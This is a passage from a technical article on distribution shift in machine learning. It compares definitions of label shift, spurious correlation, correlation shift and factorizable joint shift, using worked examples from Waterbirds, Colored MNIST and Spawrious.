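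Jiang and Teney can consistently describe imbalance as label shift because their target is balanced. Their narrow version also meets the strict definition when it occurs alone. Both attribute values are then equally common within each label in both source and target, and the images within each group stay the same, so P(X|Y) is fixed. But the choice of a balanced target matters. If 10% of patients are sick in both source and target, adjusting a model as though the target were balanced multiplies every patient's odds of being sick by nine and turns a 10% risk into a 50% one.

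Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a shift is covariate shift or label shift. Moreo discusses a calibration method for models that are trained on nearly balanced classes and then applied to data in which a few classes dominate. The method's developers described this as covariate shift, but Moreo classifies it as label shift because only the class frequencies have changed. A count of published shifts by type would therefore depend on whose classification it used.

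### A disease that spreads through one subtype

A disease can become more common without meeting the definition of label shift. Suppose the disease in the hospital example has two subtypes, and the model flags 80% of patients with subtype A but only 30% of those with subtype B. In the source, 8% of all patients have A and 2% have B, which gives the 70% detection rate used above. In the target, 8% still have A but 22% have B, so the prevalence is again 30%.

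The model now flags only 16.5% of patients, and the confusion-matrix method estimates a prevalence of 17.7%, which misses more than half of the increase. The method assumes that the model still detects 70% of sick patients, but the detection rate has fallen to 43% because the typical sick patient has changed. P(X|Y) has changed along with P(Y), so this is not a label shift.

Even with the true prevalence, the standard correction gives an unflagged patient a 12% chance of being sick, while the actual figure is 20%. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) derives a formula for any shift in which everything possible in the target is also possible in the source. It multiplies each label's term by an extra factor, Q(x|y)/P(x|y), which equals 1 under label shift. For unflagged sick patients, this factor is about 1.9 here, because their share of all sick patients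 has risen from 30% to 57%. Calculating it requires labelled target data or knowledge of the subtypes.

As with the mix of waterbird species, using finer categories can make label shift hold again, here by treating A and B as separate labels. This works only if the source records distinguish the subtypes and the model can tell them apart. A model with only two outputs, flagged and not flagged, gives too few equations to solve for three frequencies.

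In a real epidemic, the label shift assumption can fail in several ways at once. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) notes that as the share of positive COVID-19 cases changed, so did treatment protocols, the ages of those infected and the genetic makeup of the virus.

Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal that label shift does not hold. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source examples with the estimated label weights and checking whether their features then match the target's. A large mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a good match does not prove it. In the subtype example, reweighting the source data to a prevalence of 17.7% gives exactly 16.5% flagged patients, so comparing only the flags would not reveal the problem, though comparing the symptoms might.

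### Relaxed label shift

Because exact label shift is rare, some researchers allow P(X|Y) to change a little. The definition of relaxed label shift in *RLSbench* lets the label frequencies change freely, but requires

D(P(X|Y=y), Q(X|Y=y)) ≤ ε for every label y,

where D is some measure of distance between distributions and ε is small. For the experiments, the *RLSbench* team took 14 existing datasets whose images, texts or records differ between source and target, and resampled the targets to change their label frequencies. This produced 560 pairs of source and target, on which they compared 13 methods for adapting a model with unlabelled target data.

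Most of these methods helped when label frequencies changed little, but under severe changes they often did worse than a model trained only on source data. Two simple additions together often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large label changes, and lowered it by less than half a point when there were none. One balanced the classes during training, using the model's predicted labels for the target data, and the other corrected the final predictions with estimated target frequencies. So corrections built for strict label shift can help even when P(X|Y) also changes. However, the team did not measure ε, which they say is hard to verify from finite samples. Almost any shift would qualify with a large enough ε, so the relaxed definition would add little to a claim about coverage unless ε had a fixed limit.

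Estimating prevalence itself looks more fragile. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) found that every method it tested, including EM, became much less accurate when P(X|Y) changed.

More recent theory describes how much deviation EM can tolerate. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves an error bound for the maximum-likelihood estimate, which EM computes, when a fraction λ of the target inputs comes from some unrelated distribution. For n target inputs and k labels, the squared error is at most a constant times

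λ + (k log(n/k) + ξ)/n,

where a larger ξ makes the bound more certain to hold. The bound depends on how much contamination there is but not on its kind. To be negligible, λ must be small compared with k log(n/k)/n, which for two labels and 10,000 inputs is about 0.17%.

The goal of this kind of robustness is to recover the label frequencies among the uncontaminated inputs. In the subtype example, the extra cases of B could count as contamination making up 20% of the target. A perfectly robust estimate would then be 12.5%, the prevalence among everyone else, which leaves out the cases that make up the outbreak.

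Better weights alone cannot fix such failures. A simulation in *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) uses five classes of points in a plane and prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. The sets reach 90% when label shift holds. When the variance within each class is 20% higher in the target data, they fall below 90% at every sample size, even with the true label weights. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for guarantees that must hold within each class. If the joint distribution can change in any way, unlabelled inputs show how the features have moved but cannot support such guarantees, which require a labelled sample from the target.

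## Spurious correlation

A pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays from three American hospitals came to rely on a metal token that technicians place on the patient before taking the picture. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different spots, so its position indicated which hospital the X-ray came from and therefore how common pneumonia was there. Most researchers would call this a spurious correlation, but for different reasons. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use the case to ask what is wrong with the model. The token may be irrelevant to the disease, it may not help at other hospitals, it may be something no doctor would use, or it could lead to errors that harm patients.

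They then sorted 287 machine-learning papers by the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious. Failure to generalize came up in 44% of the papers, irrelevance in 36%, harm in 28% and unlikeness to human judgement in 18%, with some papers giving several reasons. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal definition that is standard in statistics. Of these meanings, only failure to generalize necessarily involves a second distribution, so a paper can be about spurious correlation without being about distribution shift.

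### Definitions that need only one dataset

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, meaning that it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Brighter nights do not cause bigger tides, but a model could keep predicting the tides from them quite well, because a correlation that is spurious in this sense can still be stable.

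*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as an association between the label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. But an attribute associated with the label in a dataset does help to predict it there, so "non-predictive" must refer to something outside the data, such as the true causes or some other distribution. The definition doesn't specify which.

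Gardner and colleagues propose a stricter definition for language data, which counts every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious because context can always reverse what a word contributes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests this on a toy grammar that produces short restaurant reviews. In one setting of the grammar, 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Swapping pizza for sushi in any sentence leaves its sentiment unchanged, so "pizza" predicts the label without affecting it. In another setting, half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. Neither the negation nor the adjective then predicts sentiment on its own, although changing either one reverses it. Correlation with the label therefore doesn't show whether a word affects it, and Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness without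 some knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that in language tasks the label often depends on the features that researchers call spurious.

Standard benchmarks can have a spurious correlation without a distribution shift. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) compares the training and test sets of four benchmarks and notes that only Waterbirds has a shift. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair and the attribute is gender. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the training set and 6.8% in the test set, so the correlation is nearly the same in both. Yet the standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA had an average test accuracy of 94.8% and only 41.1% on its worst group. There is a shift only if the target is taken to have many more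 blond men, which scoring by the worst group in effect assumes.

### Correlation shift

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation in past data spurious if we cannot expect it to hold in the same form in future data. Its example is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows were photographed in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network relies on the landscape and fails on cows photographed on a beach. This definition describes a shift only once someone specifies which future data it refers to, and Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely do so. Every correlation fails in some conceivable target, so without a limit on the targets all correlations would be spurious.

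Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, make the comparison exact. In a correlation shift,

Q(Y) = P(Y) and Q(X|Y, A) = P(X|Y, A),

so the only thing free to change is P(A|Y), the frequency of each attribute value within each label. They hold P(Y) fixed in order to keep label shift out of the definition. Waterbirds fits it closely, provided that the comparison is with its actual test set, where Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on each background.

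| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds among all images | 23% | 22% |
| Water background among waterbirds | 95% | 50% |
| Water background among landbirds | 5% | 50% |
| Water background among all images | 26% | 50% |
| Waterbirds among images with water | 85% | 22% |
| Waterbirds among images with land | 1.6% | 22% |

The label frequencies hardly change, but the background goes from strongly predicting the label to not predicting it. With the balanced target that Jiang and Teney assume, the same training set would also show a label shift, because the share of waterbirds would have to rise from 23% to 50%.

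The definition of "correlation shift" is slightly broader than the name suggests. Suppose 50% of both kinds of bird have a water background in the source and 90% of both kinds do in the target. This meets the definition because P(A|Y) has changed while P(Y) and the images within each group have not. But background and label are independent in both the source and the target. Jiang and Teney would call this a covariate shift. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring that the attribute and the label be correlated in the training data but not in the test data.

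### Why models rely on the attribute

In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background misclassifies just 240 of the 4,795 training images, including all 56 waterbirds on land. To do better, a network has to learn what separates gulls, pelicans and mallards from every kind of landbird, which is harder than telling a lake from a forest. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly argue that training tends to favour simple rules among those that fit the data, and that a large green texture is simpler to detect than a cow.

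Sagawa and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When they stopped ordinary training early, the network averaged 93.8% on test images but scored only 6.7% on its worst group, close to the 0% it would get by using only the background. With a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it harder to memorize individual images, the network averaged 97.6% on the training images but only 35.7% on the worst training group. When they trained longer without the strong penalty, it fitted every training image but still got 40% of the worst test group wrong. The most likely explanation is that the network memorized many of the exceptions.

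A network trained on Waterbirds doesn't have to rely on the background, since the bird itself predicts the label better. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this as one of the most canonical cases, in which the core features predict the label perfectly in training and the spurious ones only imperfectly. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that the most common hypothesis is instead that models turn to spurious features when the core features predict the label only partly or less well.

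Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits of MNIST, is an example of that. They made it in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, Y.
3. Choose a colour that matches Y, red for 1 and green for 0, but switch it with a probability that depends on the environment. This is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.
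4. Colour the digit.

Predicting the label from the digit is right 75% of the time in every environment. Predicting it from the colour is right 85% of the time on average in training, so a method that minimizes training error should rely on colour, but this is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments, slightly more than is possible from digit and colour alone, so the network had probably memorized some images too. It scored 17.1% in the test environment, where a network given the digits in grey scored 73.0%.

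Label noise makes a network more likely to rely on the spurious attribute. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) studies a setting in which the core features separate the classes perfectly before noise is added to the labels. A large network can fit the noisy data by using the core features and memorizing the flipped labels, or by using the attribute and memorizing the exceptions to it. In Colored MNIST, a network that uses the digit has to memorize 25% of the images, while one that uses the colour has to memorize only 15%. In Waterbirds, if the labels are nearly free of errors, using the bird leaves fewer images to memorize than using the background, so the network's preference for the background has to come from the background being simpler to learn.

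Colour in Colored MNIST is also an effect of the label, because step 3 copies it from Y. The correlation between them is spurious in the sense that it reverses in the test environment. It hardly fits the usual statistical definition of spurious, because it is due neither to chance nor to a third variable.

### How P(Y|X) changes in Colored MNIST

Jiang and Teney describe the core features of an input as "always predictive" of the label and write that a spurious correlation "implies therefore a shift of P(Y|X)". If it always did, spurious correlation could never be a case of covariate shift, which keeps P(Y|X) fixed.

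In Colored MNIST the statement is true. Take an image whose digit and colour both point to class 1, such as a red 7, and treat the two labels as equally common, which they nearly are. If the label is 1, the digit agrees with it with probability 0.75, and in the training environment with 10% colour flips the colour agrees with probability 0.9. If the label is 0, the digit misleads with probability 0.25 and the colour with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule gives

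P(Y=1|x) = (0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.675 / 0.700 ≈ 0.96.

In the test environment the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so

Q(Y=1|x) = (0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.075 / 0.300 = 0.25.

The same red 7 is almost certainly a 1 in training and probably a 0 in testing. The other combinations change as well:

| Digit points to | Colour points to | P(Y=1), 20% flips | P(Y=1), 10% flips | P(Y=1), 90% flips (test) |
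|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

There is a general rule behind these numbers. If an image x shows the attribute value a, its odds are proportional to P(x|y, a) P(a|y) P(y), and a correlation shift leaves everything in that product unchanged except P(a|y). Therefore

Q(1|x)/Q(0|x) = [P(1|x)/P(0|x)] · [Q(a|1)/Q(a|0)] / [P(a|1)/P(a|0)].

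This closely resembles the correction for label shift, with the attribute's frequencies in place of the label's. For the red 7, the old odds are 27 to 1. The colour used to multiply the odds by 9 and now divides them by 9, so the new odds are 27/81, or 1 to 3. In Waterbirds, a bird too blurred to recognize has an 85% chance of being a waterbird if there is water behind it. If the backgrounds are evenly split and the label frequencies stay the same, the chance falls to 23%, the share of waterbirds.

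### When the image fixes the label

The rule also shows when nothing changes. If an image leaves no doubt about its label, the odds are infinite or zero, and no finite factor can alter them. Spelled out, the argument that a spurious correlation can leave P(Y|X) alone has three premises:

1. The image fixes the label. Two images that look exactly alike never have different labels in the source.
2. The images within each group have the same distribution in the source and the target.
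3. Every group in the target also occurs in the source.

A picture x of a gull in a forest is never labeled "landbird" in the source (premise 1), so x has probability zero in both landbird groups. The same is true in the target (premise 2), which has no other landbird groups that could contain x (premise 3). The probability of "landbird" given x is therefore zero in the target too. The same reasoning works for any other image, so Q(Y|X) = P(Y|X) wherever the two distributions overlap. But P(X) has changed, because gulls in forests have become more common. This is a covariate shift by the strict definition, and the implication that Jiang and Teney draw fails.

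Jiang and Teney build their shifts by resampling the groups of an existing dataset, so premises 2 and 3 are already part of their setting, and the dispute is mainly about premise 1. However, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) shows that premise 2 is not a safe assumption in general. Most methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in the smallest group of Waterbirds changed moderately.

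There is a good case that P(Y|X) is stable for photographs with human labels, provided the annotators work the same way everywhere. In the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, a student points out that datasets often use several annotators per image to make the labels close to deterministic. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) likewise states that in most human-labelled datasets the core features contain all the information the input carries about the label. It makes an exception for blurred objects, where annotators may rely on the background.

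The premise is much weaker when the label comes from somewhere other than the input. The students give the example of an X-ray labeled with a biopsy result. Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes another example, predicting from clinical notes whether a patient will die. Two patients with the same notes can have different outcomes, and an attribute such as the hospital may provide some information about which outcome is more likely.

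Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, which is why the work on hierarchical ambiguity sets also used a corrected version. If an error affects a whole species, the label is still a function of the image, though not the one a biologist would choose. Random errors break that premise. Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the bird's label, so a landbird wrongly labelled "waterbird" would usually stand in front of water, and the background would help to predict the error.

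Label noise is also not enough by itself to change P(Y|X). Suppose that the colours in Colored MNIST depended on the preliminary label, which is determined by the digit, instead of the label after flipping. The colour would then carry no information about the flips. A 7 would have a 75% chance of the label 1 in every environment, whether it was red or green, and the shift would be a covariate shift with noisy labels. It would also no longer be a correlation shift as Yi and colleagues define it, because the mix of digits among, say, red images with label 1 would differ between environments. So P(Y|X) changes only if the attribute carries information about the label that the core features do not.

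Published definitions do not settle whether P(Y|X) must change in a correlation shift. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) requires the source and target to share the same labelling function, which fits the noise-free case but is hard to reconcile with P(Y|X) having to change. Yet the paper includes Colored MNIST among its test datasets, where the image does not fully determine the label.

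The definition of Yang and colleagues has the opposite difficulty. For a spurious correlation they require, in the training data,

P(a|y, x_core) ≫ P(a|x_core).

If the core features x_core fully determine the label y, the two sides are equal and the inequality can never hold. Taken literally, the definition implies that Waterbirds would contain no spurious correlation if every bird were recognizable, although Yang and colleagues list it as an example. The definition makes sense only if x_core leaves some doubt about the label, or if it is meant to describe a model that does not extract all of x_core.

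### A model that has learned only the attribute

The best reply on behalf of Jiang and Teney is that no model works with the full P(Y|X). A network that has learned only the background reduces a photograph to "water" or "land", and the label probabilities given that background do change. The probability of a waterbird given a water background is 85% in the training set and 22% in the test set. This change affects the network even though a careful observer could identify every bird.

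*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) defines a spurious correlation in terms of Φ(X), which is whatever a model extracts from the input. Φ contains a spurious correlation if P(Y|Φ(X)) depends on the environment. In the paper's example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. If 85% of them turn out to be ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the relationship between the classifier's features and illness differs between the hospitals, and one may suspect a spurious correlation. A classifier that is calibrated in every environment at once contains no spurious correlation, at least with respect to those environments. Researchers can therefore check for spurious correlations without first naming the attribute involved, but they need labelled data from more than one environment.

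The reply keeps the statement true by making it about P(Y|Φ(X)), which depends on the model as well as on the two distributions. The same shift would then be a spurious correlation for a network that uses the background but not for one that uses the bird. But a taxonomy of shifts is supposed to classify pairs of distributions before anyone has trained a model on them, and Jiang and Teney want to choose a training method from the dataset alone.

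The idea also covers more than one type of shift. When the label frequencies change, P(Y|Φ(X)) generally changes for any set of features that don't fully determine the label, as in the hospital whose pneumonia model needed new probabilities during an outbreak. A plain label shift would therefore count as a spurious correlation. Wald and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the environment does not act on the label directly.

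### Where the type remains distinct

Spurious correlation is not a special case of label shift, which requires P(X|Y) to stay the same. When the share of waterbirds shown on land rises from 5% to 50%, P(X|Y) changes because more of the waterbird pictures have land backgrounds.

Spurious correlation also differs from covariate shift in the narrow sense of Jiang and Teney. Suppose that half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water in both source and target, but that bird and background match in 95% of the source images and 50% of the target images. The label and attribute frequencies don't change, so this is neither label shift nor covariate shift in the narrow sense. In a table of groups, the association between label and attribute is a separate quantity from their frequencies, and the odds ratio is one way to measure it.

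Spurious correlation differs from covariate shift in the strict sense only for some tasks. The two differ in Colored MNIST, and probably in much medical prediction, but not in Waterbirds if its photographs are clear and its labels consistent. Jiang and Teney's sentence would be correct if it said that P(Y|A) shifts and that P(Y|X) may shift too.

The overlap matters in practice because a model can fail for two different reasons. In the noise-free case, the right answer for each image stays the same and the network has learned the wrong rule. In the noisy case, even the best possible rule for the source is wrong for the target. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the two using new versions of Colored MNIST. In one, selection bias creates the link between colour and label, and P(Y|X) stays fixed. According to their theory, ordinary training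 then converges on the right predictor as the data grow. When the colour depends on the label, as in the original, or shares a hidden cause with it, ordinary training remains biased even with unlimited data.

In practice, though, data is limited. The later work on the information bottleneck observes that ordinary training also fails on classification tasks whose core features are fully informative, including the selection-bias version of Colored MNIST. Waterbirds, with 56 images in its smallest group, fits the same pattern. So a spurious correlation can seriously hurt performance even when it is formally a covariate shift, and calling it one would hide the reason.

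The two cases also differ in how ignoring the attribute affects accuracy. In Waterbirds, a perfect bird classifier would lose no accuracy by ignoring the background, whatever the backgrounds in the target. In Colored MNIST, someone who ignores the colour is right 75% of the time in every environment. That is 65 points better than following the colour in the test environment, but 15 points worse in the training environment with 10% flips. Whether to use the colour therefore depends on which target one expects.

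## Which shifts the three types can produce together

Suppose researchers want to predict people's health from their wealth but have data from only one hospital. Its patients are sicker than the general population and also richer, so both the labels and the inputs differ from those in the target. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, use this example to introduce a type of shift that covers such cases. In a factorizable joint shift, the importance weight is a function of the input times a function of the label:

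w(x, y) = Q(x, y)/P(x, y) = h(x) g(y).

Here h depends on whether a person is rich or poor, and g on whether the person is healthy or unwell. If g is constant, the shift is a covariate shift, and if h is constant, it is a label shift. The two functions are not unique, since doubling h and halving g leaves the weight unchanged.

### Combining label shift and covariate shift

Tasche (2026) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that factorizable joint shifts are exactly the shifts that label shift and covariate shift can produce together, and credits the observation to Dong and colleagues. The proof assumes that anything possible in the target is also possible in the source.

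The overall weight of any sequence of label shifts and covariate shifts from P to Q is the product of the weights of the steps, because the intermediate distributions cancel. With one intermediate distribution R, for instance, Q/P = (R/P) · (Q/R). Each label shift contributes a function of y and each covariate shift a function of x. Multiplying the functions of x together gives h(x), and multiplying the functions of y together gives g(y), so the overall weight has the required form h(x)g(y).

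For the converse, start with any weight h(x) g(y). Let c be the average of g(y) over the source, and define

R(x, y) = P(x, y) g(y)/c,

where dividing by c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight R/P depends only on y, so the step from P to R is a label shift. The remaining step has the weight

Q(x, y)/R(x, y) = c h(x),

which depends only on x, so it is a covariate shift. A hundred label and covariate shifts in a row therefore cannot reach anything that one of each could not.

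The combination can look like neither of its parts. Suppose that the bird program sees only the background, and that 100 source images have these counts:

| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 45 | 5 |
| Landbird | 5 | 45 |

Tripling the number of waterbirds is a label shift. Water then appears in 140 of 200 images, and a covariate shift can bring it back to 100 of 200:

| | Water | Land |
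|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 96.4 | 25 |
| Landbird | 3.6 | 75 |

Half of the images have a water background, as in the source. But the chance of a waterbird has risen from 90% to 96% on water and from 10% to 25% on land. P(X) is the same and P(Y|X) has changed, which is how Michel defines concept shift. So label shift and covariate shift can together produce some concept shifts.

They cannot produce all of them. Under a factorizable joint shift with two labels, h(x) cancels from the odds:

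Q(1|x)/Q(0|x) = [P(1|x)/P(0|x)] · [g(1)/g(0)].

Every input's odds change by the same factor, which is 3 in the example. He et al. describe the biases in the inputs and labels as statistically independent. In the 2022 paper on factorizable joint shift, Tasche objects that the property has little to do with statistical independence and suggests the name "scaled density ratios" shift, which fits this formula better. Tasche also shows that a concept shift that leaves both P(X) and P(Y) unchanged is never factorizable if there are two labels and the inputs give some information about the label but never determine it.

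Colored MNIST shows the same limit. From the training environment with 10% colour flips to the test environment, the odds of label 1 fall by a factor of 81 for red images and rise by a factor of 81 for green ones. No sequence of label and covariate shifts can do that, because any such sequence changes the odds of label 1 by the same factor for red and green images.

### Why the odds ratio stays the same

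In a table of groups, a label shift multiplies each row by a constant. Covariate shift in Jiang and Teney's narrow sense, a change in how common each attribute value is, multiplies each column by a constant. The odds ratio of the source table above is

(45 × 45)/(5 × 5) = 81.

Doubling the waterbirds and tripling the images with water gives this table:

| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 270 | 10 |
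| Landbird | 15 | 45 |

The totals are now far from balanced, but the odds ratio is (270 × 45)/(10 × 15), which is still 81. Multiplying rows or columns by constants never changes the odds ratio, because each constant appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. According to *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024), the statistician Yule was already discussing this property in 1912.

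A balanced table has 25 images in each cell and an odds ratio of 1. Label shift and narrow covariate shift cannot turn the source table into a balanced one, however strong they are, because neither changes the odds ratio. The source table already has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and of water and land backgrounds, so its only imbalance is in how often each type of bird appears on each background.

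The converse also holds. Lin (2026), in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation*, proves that two tables with positive cells and the same odds ratio differ only by row and column constants. To see why, divide each cell of one table by the matching cell of the other, and call the results r₁₁, r₁₀, r₀₁ and r₀₀. If the odds ratios are equal, then

r₁₁ r₀₀ = r₁₀ r₀₁.

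If the constants are r₁₁ and r₀₁ for the two rows, and 1 and r₁₀/r₁₁ for the two columns, their products equal all four ratios. Label shift and narrow covariate shift together can therefore produce every positive table with an odds ratio of 81, and no other table.

Lin also gives a formula for the one table with a given odds ratio ω in which the two labels are equally common and the two attribute values are equally common. Label and attribute agree in √ω/(1 + √ω) of its cases. The Waterbirds training set has an odds ratio of about 360, which gives 95%. Reweighting it until half the images show waterbirds and half have water backgrounds would still leave 95% of the birds on their usual background.

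The argument applies to weights that multiply whole rows and columns of the table. If the bird and background can be identified with certainty from each photograph, a weight that depends on the photograph can change each of the four groups separately. The noise-free Waterbirds shift can therefore also count as a strict covariate shift.

### What spurious correlation adds

A change in correlation uses weights that depend jointly on the label and the attribute. For example, dividing the two agreeing cells of the source table by nine leaves five images in every cell. For any other target table with positive cells, multiplying the agreeing cells by a suitable constant gives the target's odds ratio. By Lin's result, multiplying each row and each column by its own constant can then produce the target table.

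Together, the three types can therefore produce any two-by-two table of label and attribute with positive cells. Such a table has three free numbers, and each type controls one: the label frequency, the attribute frequency or the odds ratio. Geenens (2019) notes in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* that these three numbers determine the whole table.

This result requires a broad definition of spurious correlation. Under the strict definition, a spurious correlation holds in the source but not in the target, so the shift changes the odds ratio from some other value to 1. This excludes shifts that weaken the correlation (from 81 to 4), reverse it (from 81 to 1/81), or create one where the source had none. The three types can turn any table into any other only if these shifts also count. Jiang and Teney can use the strict definition because they always compare the source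 with a balanced target, whose odds ratio is 1.

The result also does not determine how much of a given shift belongs to each type, because the same target distribution can be described in more than one way. In Waterbirds, the odds ratio falls from about 360 in the training set to 1 in the test set, and water backgrounds become more common. Counted this way, the shift combines a change in correlation with a narrow covariate shift, but by Yi and colleagues' definition it is almost entirely a correlation shift.

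Wiles and colleagues have no separate label shift and divide the three numbers differently. P(A) is one of them, and P(Y|A) is the other two, the odds of a waterbird on water and on land. They count any change in these odds as spurious correlation, even if both odds are multiplied by the same factor, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged. In the earlier example, where the odds rose from 9 to 27 on water and from 1/9 to 1/3 on land, they would classify the shift as a changed correlation even though the odds ratio was still 81. A scheme with a separate label shift can distinguish changes that alter the odds ratio from those that don't.

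### More classes and attribute values

With K classes and M attribute values, the table has KM − 1 free numbers. The class frequencies use K − 1 of them and the attribute frequencies M − 1, which leaves

(KM − 1) − (K − 1) − (M − 1) = (K − 1)(M − 1)

numbers to describe how classes and attribute values go together. A two-by-two table has one such interaction term. Ten classes and five attribute values have 36, against only 13 numbers for all the frequencies.

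The odds-ratio argument also applies to larger tables, which have a set of odds ratios instead of one. *Identifying treatment effects on categorical outcomes in IV models* (2025) states that multiplying rows and columns by constants leaves all the odds ratios unchanged, and that positive tables with the same odds ratios differ only by such constants. So the three types still cover every positive table, if a change in any odds ratio counts as spurious correlation. In a large table, spurious correlation then includes most of the ways the data can shift, and two shifts of this type may have little in common.

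Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, built a benchmark to compare two such patterns. They used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in front of six backgrounds. In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own typical background in training, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The rest have a background that all the breeds share. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds share another pair, and the test set swaps the pairs. The hardest many-to-many version looks like this:

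| | Beach | Snow | Desert | Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog and dachshund | Training | Training | Test | Test |
| Labrador and corgi | Test | Test | Training | Training |

Lynch and colleagues write that many-to-many correlations cannot be broken down into one-to-one correlations, but the many-to-many version in the table meets their formal definition of a one-to-one correlation. The definition requires only that each breed have a matching background that goes with it more often than chance in training and less often in the test set. Bulldogs can be matched with beaches, dachshunds with snow, labradors with deserts and corgis with mountains. These four pairs leave out half of the pattern, because bulldogs also appear on snow and dachshunds on beaches. Still, many-to-many correlations do not need a fourth type of shift, because both kinds of correlation are patterns in how often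 each breed appears with each background.

The empty cells are a bigger problem for the claim that three types suffice. Every breed and every background in the table above occurs in training, but none of the test combinations do. Reweighting the training data can't turn it into the test data, because there are no training pictures of bulldogs in the desert. This also differs from an unseen-attribute shift, in which a background is missing from training altogether. That happens in one of Spawrious's one-to-one versions, which tests corgis on snow although none of its training pictures show snow.

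A standard image network with ordinary training reached 65.7% accuracy on the hardest one-to-one version and 47.0% on the hardest many-to-many version. On the easiest versions, the scores were nearly equal, at 72.2% and 72.5%. The gap on the hard versions does not show that many-to-many correlations are harder in themselves, because the versions also differ in which backgrounds they pair with which breeds, and Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well ordinary training did.

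### Several attributes at once

With more than one attribute, some correlations do not show up in any table of the label and a single attribute. Suppose that the bird photographs also differ in the time of day:

| | Water, day | Land, day | Water, night | Land, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Landbird | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Waterbirds are mostly on water by day and mostly on land by night. Day and night together have 50 images for each combination of bird and background, so the odds ratio for that pair is 1. It is also 1 for bird and time of day, and for background and time of day. Jiang and Teney's measures would all be 0.5, the value for no shift, whether a researcher checked background or time of day. Yet a program that ignored the bird and used only background and time of day would be right 90% of the time on these data, but only 50% of the time on balanced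 data.

The odds ratio of bird and background is 81 by day and 1/81 by night. Dividing one by the other gives 6,561, an example of what *Posterior Invariance of Multiplicative Contrasts under Margin Constraints in Contingency Tables* (2026) calls a higher-order odds ratio. For N two-valued variables, counting the label as one of them, Lin gives the number of terms that describe relations between variables as

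2ᴺ − N − 1.

For the label and two attributes, the number is four, one for each of the three pairs of variables and one for all three together. It is 57 for the label and five attributes in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment on celebrity photographs.

A researcher can combine the two attributes into a single one with four values, such as "water, day". The pattern then counts as an ordinary spurious correlation between that attribute and the label. This works only if the researcher knows which attributes to combine and every combination occurs in the source.

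### Recognizing a mixed shift without labels

So far we have assumed that the target distribution is known. In practice, researchers often have only unlabelled target data, and then a description that covers more shifts can make it harder to tell which one has occurred.

Take the source table with 45, 5, 5 and 45 images again, and suppose that 70% of the unlabelled target images have a water background. If this is a covariate shift, 90% of the images with water and 10% of those with land show waterbirds, which makes 66% in total. If it is a label shift, the confusion-matrix method gives (70% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 75%. Each assumption gives a single answer. If the shift may be any combination of the two, there are infinitely many:

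| Factor by which the odds of a waterbird change | Share of waterbirds in the target |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 54% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 66% |
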